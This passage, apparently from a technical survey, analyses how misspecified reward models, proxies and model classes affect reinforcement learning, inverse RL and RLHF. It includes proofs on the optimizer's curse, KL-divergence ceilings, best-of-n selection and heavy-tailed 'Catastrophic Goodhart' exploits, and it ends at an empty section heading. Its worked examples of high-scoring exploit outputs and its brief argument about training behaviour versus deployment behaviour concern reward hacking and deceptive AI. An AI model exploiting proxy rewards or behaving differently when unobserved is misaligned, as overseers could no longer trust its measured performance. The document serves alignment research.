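In supervised learning, a slightly wrong model class usually increases the error only slightly. In reinforcement learning, it can make the number of samples needed grow exponentially with the length of the task, as Du, Kakade and colleagues show in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019).

Du and colleagues study an agent in a binary tree with H levels. The agent goes left or right at each level, and only one of the 2^(H−1) final states gives a reward. They assign each state a list of d numbers, called features, and the agent tries to predict future reward as a weighted sum of them.

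1. Give every state a random feature vector of length 1. In high dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the product of any two different ones is at most some small δ in size.
2. At each level, only one state leads to the reward. Use that state's own feature vector as the weights.
3. The weighted sum is then 1 for that state and within δ of 0 for all others, so it predicts future reward everywhere to within δ.

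Good weights therefore exist, but the features contain almost no information about them, and the agent still has to search for the reward. The agent needs on the order of min(2^H, e^(dδ²/16)) attempts to find, with 90% probability, a policy that earns at least half the possible reward. With 50 levels, an error of 0.1 and about 55,000 features, both terms are about 10¹⁵. The result holds even if the agent knows everything about the tree except where the reward is.

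If the features predicted future reward exactly, a polynomial number of attempts would be enough in a deterministic environment like this one. Realisability of the policy class helps less. Du and colleagues prove another exponential lower bound for cases where a linear rule gives the optimal policy exactly and with a clear margin. The difficulty goes away if the agent can watch an expert, and good coverage of the states an optimal policy visits also helps.

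These are worst-case results for a reward that gives no signal until the agent reaches the rewarding state. They also do not support the claim that optimisation causes harm, because an agent that never finds that state is unsuccessful but its true reward has not declined.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, which requires a behavioural model linking preferences to actions. The three usual models are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward, and causal entropy maximisation, in which the agent trades reward against keeping its choices random. All three treat people as optimal apart from noise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever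 be exactly right, so it is important to know which errors in the model the inference can tolerate. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this both there and in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they look for necessary and sufficient conditions for each behavioural model to be robust.

Some modeling mistakes are harmless. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the inferred difference in reward is (ln 4)/β, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The difference is 1.39 if we assume β = 1 and 0.69 if we assume β = 2, but tea has the higher inferred reward either way.

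Systematic mistakes can reverse the ranking. If a person wants to quit smoking but gives in on 90% of occasions, the same method with β = 1 estimates that smoking is worth 2.2 more to them than abstaining. More observations make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. Researchers have tried to reduce such errors by adding human biases to the model by hand or by learning the behavioural model from data. But the smoker's choices fit "wants to smoke" and "wants to quit but gives in" equally well, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which is right.

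### Pooling people who disagree

RLHF usually fits one reward function to comparisons from many annotators. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the class is misspecified however large the network is.

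The fitted rewards then depend on which pairs the developers ask about. If they ask about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If they ask only about A against B and B against C, the fitted reward drops by ln 2 from A to B and again from B to C. The model then predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, but only a third do. A policy trained on this reward would favour A only because of which pairs the developers asked about.

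With only two responses, A and B, the class can fit the comparisons perfectly and the reward can still be wrong. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from A compared with B, and 40% lose 5. The comparisons record only which response each person prefers, so A gets the higher reward. If the developers want to maximise average benefit, A is worse than B by an average of 1.4 per person. A larger class would not help, because the reward is misspecified but the class is not.

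### Safety proofs that need the truth in the class

Some of the most general safety theorems for learning agents assume realisability. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that keeps a posterior over models of the world. The agent selects the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It lets a trusted mentor choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

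Let E be any event that has never happened, subject to a limit on how hard it is to compute whether E occurs. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent itself causes E for the first time with probability at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior weight of the true world.

1. Take a copy of the true world in which all rewards become zero once E happens. The class contains this copy, with prior weight c·w.
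2. Until E happens, the copy and the true world make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. The weight of the true world rarely falls far below w, because the probability that it ever drops below w/k is at most 1/k.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always considers the copy. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

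The designers don't have to describe E, or even know that it is possible. But if w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true world already has a large weight when the agent takes over.

If the true world is missing from the class, w is zero, the bound is meaningless, and the proof fails at step 2. Steps 1 and 3 would also work with a wrong model, provided its weight never fell below a known level. Realisability guarantees such a level for the true model, but nothing guarantees one for a wrong model. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the best model lost most of its weight for a long time.

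Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove related results for an agent that imitates a demonstrator. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, while requests for help become rare. Only the demonstrator has to be in the class, so the results hold however complicated the world is.

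In a test with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps and caused none of the bad outcomes. The theorem guarantees far less. With that test's settings, its bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is under about e^(−6×10¹⁹). In practice, the theorem covers only things the demonstrator would essentially never do.

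### Can the class be made rich enough?

The usual defence of realisability is to make the class enormous. Cohen and Hutter call the premise "innocuous" for a class containing every world that a program can, in a certain sense, simulate, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. Such a prior only has to give the true world some weight, and can give other worlds more.

But a richer class leaves less prior weight for each member. If the shortest program for the true world takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Before the pessimistic agent has spent any time with a mentor, it would need 1 − β to be even smaller than that. The agent that considers all these programs is also intractable, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge.

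A deeper objection is that a real agent is part of its world. An exact model of the world has to include the agent and its computations, so the agent cannot run such a model step by step with only part of the world's computing power. Restricting the class to fast programs makes the agent computable, but comparing many fast programs takes longer than running any one of them, so a world that contains the agent may fall outside the class. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this objection for imitation. They write that the realisability their theorems assume is often infeasible because a computational model never matches a real demonstrator exactly. They hope approximate realisability will be enough, but have not proved it.

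Realisability also supports an argument against deceptive behaviour. Suppose developers train a system on worlds drawn from some prior, and the real world is drawn from the same prior. The system then can't distinguish training from deployment, so it can't behave well only during training. If the real world is outside the prior, it may contain cues that never appeared in training, and the argument fails.

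### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a way to learn without a complete model of the world. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions for which that is true, and it does not constrain the odd-numbered bits. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set.

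Suppose bet A pays 1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1, and bet B pays 0.6 if the next even-numbered bit is 0. Under this hypothesis, A guarantees nothing and B guarantees 0.6, so the agent chooses B. It will get 0.6 however the odd bits arise, even if the process is too complex for any agent to simulate. An ordinary Bayesian would need a correct model of the whole sequence for the same kind of guarantee. Here, the claims of one hypothesis must still be true, but they need not describe the whole sequence, so the theory weakens realisability without removing it.

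Kosoy and Appel proved that agents of this kind can update on evidence without abandoning plans they judged best at the start. Abandoning such plans is a common problem for worst-case reasoning, and their update rule avoids it by tracking the reward at stake in situations that did not occur. In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds for certain bandit problems in which an adversary picks each outcome distribution from a set. Appel and Kosoy extended the approach in 2025 to a broader class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, but did not address how to compute the policies efficiently.

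Regret in these theorems is measured against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which can be much less than the reward actually available. If every odd-numbered bit turns out to be 1, the agent that chose B has no regret in this sense, although A would have given a reward of 1. The theorems also take the reward as given, so if an infra-Bayesian agent's reward were misspecified, the guarantee would apply to the wrong quantity.

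## What does selection alone imply about over-optimisation?

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is to draw several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This involves no gradient descent and doesn't require a model class that contains the truth, so most of the problems in the previous sections don't arise. The available proofs show that the winner's score usually overstates its quality, but not that its quality declines.

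### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the company repeated the analysis many times, the estimates for a project would average out to its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the estimate for the chosen project is still too high on average. A project can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimated projects as well as good ones.

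Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a very short proof. Write v for true values and e for estimates, and let c be the chosen option and b the truly best one. Then

e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b.

The first step holds because v_b ≥ v_c, and the second because e_c ≥ e_b. The right-hand side averages zero, since b's estimate is unbiased and b doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if a worse option has any chance of getting the highest estimate.

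The size of the effect depends on the options. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 and equal true values, the average overstatement is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option then wins more often on merit. For three options spaced one unit apart it is 0.54, and two units apart 0.21. (These last two figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), since a simulation error made the original ones too small.)

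Shared errors also reduce the overstatement caused by selection. If two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, choosing the option with the higher estimate overstates its value by 0.5 on average when the errors are independent, and by zero on average when both estimates always have the same error.

Overestimating the value of the selected option is different from losing value by selecting the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two for companies that test several treatments and deploy the one with the best result. Suppose treatments A and B have true values of 10 and 8, and the experiment estimates them at 9 and 12. The company deploys B, whose estimate is 4 too high, but it loses only 2 by not deploying A. In the paper's simulations, deploying the treatment with the highest estimate did best at keeping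 this loss low, even though that estimate was biased upwards. Correcting the estimate can make the forecast more accurate without leading to a better choice of treatment.

Unbiased estimates don't guarantee that selection helps, either. Suppose one option is worth 1 and its estimate is exactly right. Two others are worth 0, and each has an estimate of +10 or −10 with equal probability. Choosing the highest estimate selects the good option only when both of the other estimates are −10, which happens 25% of the time. A random choice would select it 33% of the time. To predict how selection affects the true reward, we need to know how the errors relate to that reward.

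### How much of the gain is real

Let the proxy reward be M = G + ξ, where G is the true reward and ξ is the error. For a given prompt, all three vary across the reference policy's possible outputs. If G and ξ are jointly normal with mean zero, we can derive the expected true reward of an output with proxy reward m.

1. Let b = Cov(G, M)/Var(M), and consider the remainder G − bM. Its covariance with M is Cov(G, M) − b·Var(M), which is zero.
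2. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is.
3. So E[G | M = m] = bm = m · Cov(G, M)/Var(M).

If G and ξ are independent, b is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), the slope Gao and colleagues used. Best-of-n selects using only the scores, so the selected sample's average true reward is b times its average score.

Let G and ξ be independent with variance 1, so b is one half and M has standard deviation √2. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51, so the winner's average score is about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55.

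| Candidates n | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Half of the predicted gain is error at every n, but the true reward keeps rising as n grows, with diminishing returns. Doubling the true reward from its level at n = 100 would take roughly two million candidates.

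Because the formula is linear, selection under joint normality can't make the true reward rise and then fall. The true reward keeps rising with the proxy if b is positive and falls from the start if b is negative, which requires the error to be strongly negatively related to the true reward. A peak requires something else, such as errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The formula also corrects for the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. In the example, this halves every score. The winner's adjusted score is then right on average, but the same candidate still wins. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know where to get the probability distributions the adjustment requires.

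### Errors that do no harm

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a constant error to show that a badly calibrated proxy need not cause any decline in true reward. If the reward model scores every output c points too high, then M = G + c and the outputs keep their true order, so best-of-n picks the same output it would have picked using the true reward. In the regression formula, Cov(G, M) equals Var(M), so the slope is 1. The model overstates the reward by c both before and after selection.

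The constant c can also differ between prompts. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine it, because the annotators' choices depend only on differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt. It matters when developers compare scores across prompts. For example, if they keep only the highest-scoring responses in a large dataset, they will keep too many from prompts where c is large.

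An error that varies can be harmless too. If M = 2G, the error is G, with variance 1 as before. The slope is still one half, so half of the gain in M is still error. But M ranks the candidates exactly as G does, so the best of 100 has a true reward of 2.51, compared with 1.77 when the error was independent noise. The proportion of the gain that is error therefore doesn't determine how much true reward selection has missed.

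### A ceiling on the error

A more general result limits how much error any optimised policy can gain, given its KL divergence from the reference policy. It requires the error ξ to be sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of e^(λ(ξ − ξ̄)) under the reference policy must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ, where ξ̄ is the average error under that policy.

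The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them.

1. For any function f of the output, the average of e^f under π_ref is at least the average of e^f · π_ref/π under π. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the log of an average is at least the average of the log, gives ln E_ref[e^f] ≥ E_π[f] − KL(π‖π_ref).
2. Set f = λ(ξ − ξ̄) with λ > 0. The sub-Gaussian condition then gives λ · E_π[ξ − ξ̄] ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.
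3. Divide by λ and choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2·KL)/σ. The result is E_π[ξ] − ξ̄ ≤ σ√(2·KL).

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applies this inequality to the reward and notes that no algorithm can exceed the resulting upper bound. The same reasoning applies to the error.

To use the ceiling for best-of-n, we need the KL divergence that selection produces. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. If all outputs have different scores and each is very rare, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density. Since ln u then averages −1/n, the result is

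KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n moves towards the better one, and the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when every output is unlikely. If the most likely output has probability δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.002 for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁷.

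In the normal example at n = 100, the KL divergence is thus at most 3.6, and with σ = 1 the ceiling on the average error is √(2 × 3.6), or about 2.7. The actual average error is 1.77. Most of the difference arises because the ceiling also applies to selecting directly for error. Picking the candidate with the largest ξ out of 100 would give an average error of 2.51.

The change-of-measure inequality for reward models gives a much weaker limit, but it needs no condition on the tails. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For n = 100, the inequality therefore limits the average size of the error to 100 times its value under that policy, or about 80.

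### What the ceiling can and cannot certify

Since the true reward is the proxy minus the error, the ceiling implies that

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ√(2·KL).

For the best of 100 candidates, this guarantees a gain of at least 3.55 − 2.69 = 0.86. The guarantee doesn't require G and ξ to be independent, and it would also hold for a policy trained in some other way.

σ is hard to know, and it can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. In an earlier example, a bad output had reference probability 0.001 and an error of 1, and all other outputs had no error. The standard deviation is 0.03, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.27. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 0.51 and its average error rose by 0.13. The correct ceiling on this rise is 0.27, but a developer who used the standard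 deviation would calculate a ceiling of 0.03, and the actual rise would be four times that. A small sample from the reference policy would probably contain no bad outputs.

Bounded errors avoid this problem, because σ is then at most half the width of their range. Wahi states the ceiling for this case as the width times √(KL/2). But if errors lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling exceeds 1 once best-of-n uses 20 or more candidates, so it no longer rules anything out.

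A larger KL divergence also doesn't always mean a larger error. In one of Wahi's examples, the reference policy gives three worthless outputs equal probability, and the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference, but its overstatement is 0.15, down from the reference's 0.33. Another policy, which moves a little probability from the third output to the second, has a divergence of only 0.013 but an overstatement of 0.40.

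The ceiling alone doesn't explain the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Mroueh's explanation uses a related inequality, but also assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence as optimisation gets stronger. In the independent normal example, the overestimate grows only with the square root of that divergence, so the assumption eventually fails, and the true reward never declines.

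### Choosing between options with noisy scores

In best-of-n, the reward model is fixed and the candidates are random. Developers also face the reverse situation, in which the options are fixed and their scores are noisy, such as when they compare saved versions of a model on a small benchmark. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a ceiling for this case. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, φᵢ its measured score, and T the option that the developer chooses. If the noise in every score is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

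|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2·I(T; φ)).

I(T; φ), the mutual information between the choice and the scores, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of the scores given the choice and their distribution before the choice is known. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each possible choice and averaging gives the result.

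If the developer chooses before seeing the scores, both the information and the bias are zero. If m options are equally good and the developer picks the one with the highest score, the information is ln m. For 20 saved models whose benchmark scores have normal noise with a standard deviation σ of one percentage point, the highest score is at most about 2.4 points too high on average. Picking at random from the top m₀ options lowers this limit to σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)), or about 1.5 points for the top six or seven.

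Using information about the data to make a selection causes no bias if that information is unrelated to the noise in the scores. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who measures many biological markers, picks the one that varies most and reports its average. For normally distributed data, a sample's average is independent of its variance, so this selection does not bias the average.

Repeated feedback can make the bias much larger. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who has n examples with coin-flip labels and k − 1 random features. The analyst measures how well each feature predicts the labels, keeps those that did better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined rule's true accuracy is 50%, but on the same data it appears to be 55% when k = n/10 and 67% when k = n.

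The analyst asked k questions but used the answers to choose one of up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules, so the information can be as large as (k − 1) ln 2, not ln k. Russo and Zou's formula then limits the overstatement to about 19 percentage points for k = n/10 and 59 for k = n. The actual overstatements were 5 and 17 points.

Training a classifier is a selection of this kind, where the noise is in the labels. For fixed inputs, Russo and Zou show that the average gap between true and training error is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the information between the n labels and the trained model's predictions. A network that memorises coin-flip labels has I = n ln 2, so the limit is 0.59, the same figure as in the Occam bound. The VC dimension also puts an upper limit on I, but I can be far smaller if training favours some rules over others.

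Selection supports the part of the overfitting argument that says measured performance overstates true performance. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, describe the optimizer's curse as closely related to overfitting. When a decision is chosen to minimise average loss on a sample, that average understates the decision's true loss. The proof does not show that true performance gets worse as the search continues.

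### What the proofs require

| Result | What the proof uses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | Unbiased estimates, and a chosen estimate at least as high as the best option's | The chosen estimate is too high on average, or at best exactly right |
| Normal regression formula | Jointly normal true reward and error, and a choice that depends only on scores | True reward changes in a straight line with the proxy |
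| Donsker–Varadhan ceiling | Sub-Gaussian error under the reference policy and a finite KL divergence | Optimisation adds at most σ√(2·KL) to the average error |
| Russo and Zou's ceiling | Sub-Gaussian noise in each score | The overstatement is at most σ√(2·I) on average |
| Best-of-n divergence | Independent draws from the reference policy | KL is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n |

Selection does not add to the overstatement if all candidates have the same error, or if the choice does not depend on the score, as when it is made in advance.

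None of the proofs uses the capacity of a model class. Giving the policy or the reward model more parameters changes these results only if it changes the distribution of candidates or errors. Convergence doesn't matter either, since a computer can find the highest of 100 scores exactly. Realisability matters only in that a reward model with no error would not overstate any candidate's quality. Best-of-n uses independent draws, but developers create these themselves by sampling from one fixed policy.

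### Is gradient training a form of selection?

RLHF usually changes a network's weights instead of picking from a list of outputs, and only some of the results above apply to networks trained this way.

The Donsker–Varadhan ceiling applies directly to gradient training, without an analogy to selection, because its proof compares only the final policy and the reference policy. The KL divergence is also finite for ordinary language models, since they give every possible text some probability.

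The regression formula has a stricter condition. It holds if training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so that π(y) = π_ref(y) · w(M(y)) for some function w. Outputs with equal scores then keep their relative probabilities, so their average true reward stays at E[G | M]. Best-of-n has this form, and so does the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which is a softer kind of selection with w proportional to e^(M/β). In the normal example, a penalised policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 has an average proxy reward of 3.80 and an average true reward of 1.90, both slightly higher than for the best of 100 candidates.

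Gradient steps generally don't have this form, even in the tabular case. Suppose the reference policy gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The proxy scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. Selection would raise A and B by the same proportion. But the policy gradient weights each output by its current probability, so at the first step A's probability rises at a relative rate of 0.24 and B's at 0.09.

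Suppose the true rewards are 0.8 for A, 1.8 for B and 0 for C. Under the reference policy, outputs with a score of 1 have an average true reward of 1, so the regression approach predicts a true reward of 1 once C has disappeared. Policy gradient keeps increasing A's share relative to B's, so the average true reward ends up below 1. If A had a higher true reward than B, the average would end up above 1.

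In a large network, shared weights add further differences, since an update can also make answers more likely merely because they resemble a high-scoring one. Wahi uses exponential reweighting in numerical examples, but calls it a surrogate for flexible policy optimisation and says it does not model how neural networks train. Applying the regression formula to a trained network is therefore an analogy unless someone shows that the probability changes depend mainly on the score.

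The optimizer's curse falls between these two cases. We can treat each policy as an option and its average proxy reward as the estimate of its value. The proof then requires the trained policy's average proxy reward to be at least as high as the truly best policy's, which may not hold if training stops at a local peak. It also requires the estimate for the truly best policy to be unbiased over the random choice of training comparisons. A reward model can fail this condition if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

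The best-of-n results apply, with n = 10, when developers train a model ten times with different random seeds and keep the run with the highest proxy reward. They don't cover a single longer run, so Maier and colleagues had to assume that more training acts like stricter selection.

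## When does selecting on a proxy make the true outcome worse?

When a developer picks the highest-scoring output, the proxy almost always overstates the actual gain. The true reward falls only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

### What decline requires

Let u be an output's proxy rank, the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher, and let q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call q the calibration curve. The best of n candidates has rank density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is V(n) = ∫ q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du. One more candidate changes this by

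V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dq(u).

A new candidate changes the selection only if it outranks the current best. The factor uⁿ is the probability that all n existing candidates rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above it. Their product is the probability that the new candidate moves the selection past rank u, and dq(u) is the change in average true reward at that rank. If q never falls, no term is negative, so the true reward cannot decline at any n.

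For a jointly normal true reward G and error ξ, the slope in the regression formula is

[Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)]/Var(M), where M = G + ξ.

The proxy overstates gains when the slope is below 1 (Cov(G, ξ) > −Var(ξ)). The true reward falls only when the slope is negative (Cov(G, ξ) < −Var(G)). Here are three cases with Var(G) = 1.

| Var(ξ) | Cov(G, ξ) | Slope | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | True reward rises half as fast as the proxy |
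| 0.25 | −0.3 | 1.08 | True reward rises slightly faster than the proxy |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | True reward falls |

The true reward can decline only if the error varies more than the true reward does, because a covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The proxy would also be negatively correlated with the true reward from the start, which would show up in a modest random sample.

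### Rare outputs with top scores

If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the true reward of the selected output cannot rise and then fall as the number of candidates, n, grows, but a small group of bad outputs is enough to produce that pattern. Suppose that for 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs the proxy equals the true reward, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The other 0.1% are exploits, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5. An exploit is selected whenever at least one appears among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

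| Candidates n | Chance that an exploit wins | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.90 near n = 50 and then collapses. The error is always 0 or 15, so it has no heavy tail. The proxy is good by the usual measures, since it ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly and has a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward. The true reward falls because the outputs with the highest proxy scores are bad.

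Tests with few candidates hardly detect the problem. Without exploits, the best of ten would have a true reward of 1.54, only 0.07 more than with them. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n averages differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top 0.1% is therefore nearly undetectable until n approaches 1,000, and a test with a given number of candidates can't show that selecting from more candidates is safe.

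### Independent errors and their tails

If the error is independent of the true reward, the effect of selecting on the proxy depends on the shape of the error's distribution. For example, suppose half the outputs are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). A proxy score of s can come from a good output with error s − 1 or a bad output with error s, so the odds that the output is good are the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

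| Distribution of the error | Good outputs at score 2 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 | 94% | 60% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of a good output. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 barely helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Strict selection then returns the average true reward to one half, its value without optimisation.

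Gui and colleagues show that when the proxy's error is independent of a bounded true reward, and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, the expected true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. The normal and Laplace distributions meet this concavity condition. For any smooth, positive density that doesn't, there is a true reward with only two possible values whose expected value falls over some range of proxy scores.

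El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had found the same pattern for true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring fraction of outputs. With exponential errors, this correlation reaches zero and the true reward levels off. With power-law errors, it turns negative, and the true reward rises, then falls sharply and returns to its unoptimised average. If the true reward also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the error's, extreme scores come mostly from good outputs and the correlation approaches 1.

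El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest from this work that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least the top half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold in general, because it was derived for a bounded true reward and heavy-tailed error. With independent normal errors that have the same variance as the true reward, the correlation is 0.71 and the rule would exclude any selection, yet the true reward rises at every n.

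They also simulated log-normal errors. The true reward appeared to rise, fall and then climb to a new high, though they had doubts about the numerical accuracy. The second climb could not last, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough for Gui and colleagues' limit theorem to apply, so the true reward must eventually return to its unoptimised average.

### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy tails

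Developers often penalize KL divergence from a reference policy to keep the trained policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above it to c/t. Keep the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.
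2. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because each of those outputs scores more than t.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(score > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose that P(score > t) = 1/t³ under the original policy, and that a new policy raises the probability of outputs scoring above t to 10/t. At t = 1,000, the new policy produces these outputs 1% of the time, and its divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it produces them 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.002 nats. The gain in proxy reward is about 15 points in both cases. With an exponential tail, P(score > t) = e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold.

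The policy's usual outputs hardly change, so if the true reward has light tails, its average stays close to its average under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic, but the theorem shows that the proxy can overstate the true reward without limit, not that the true reward declines. The true reward need not rise and then fall, or end below where it started.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may reach other high-scoring policies, including some with a large divergence and possibly a high true reward. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary quality falls. A bounded reward function rules out the construction, but it can misrepresent the goal. If a trading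 system is rewarded on clipped profits, for example, all losses beyond the limit receive the same reward.

If the error ξ is independent of the true reward G and has light enough tails, lowering the penalty β raises the average true reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective weights each output by e^((G + ξ)/β), which equals e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β), and independence means the second factor has no effect on the distribution of G. The result holds whatever the shape of the error, as long as the averages of these factors are finite. Any bounded error meets that condition, so when the error is bounded, lowering β can reduce the average true reward only if the error and the true reward are dependent.

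Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B were approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were also approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible. But if the tails are light, independent error would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between the error and the true outcome.

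### Errors that depend on the true reward

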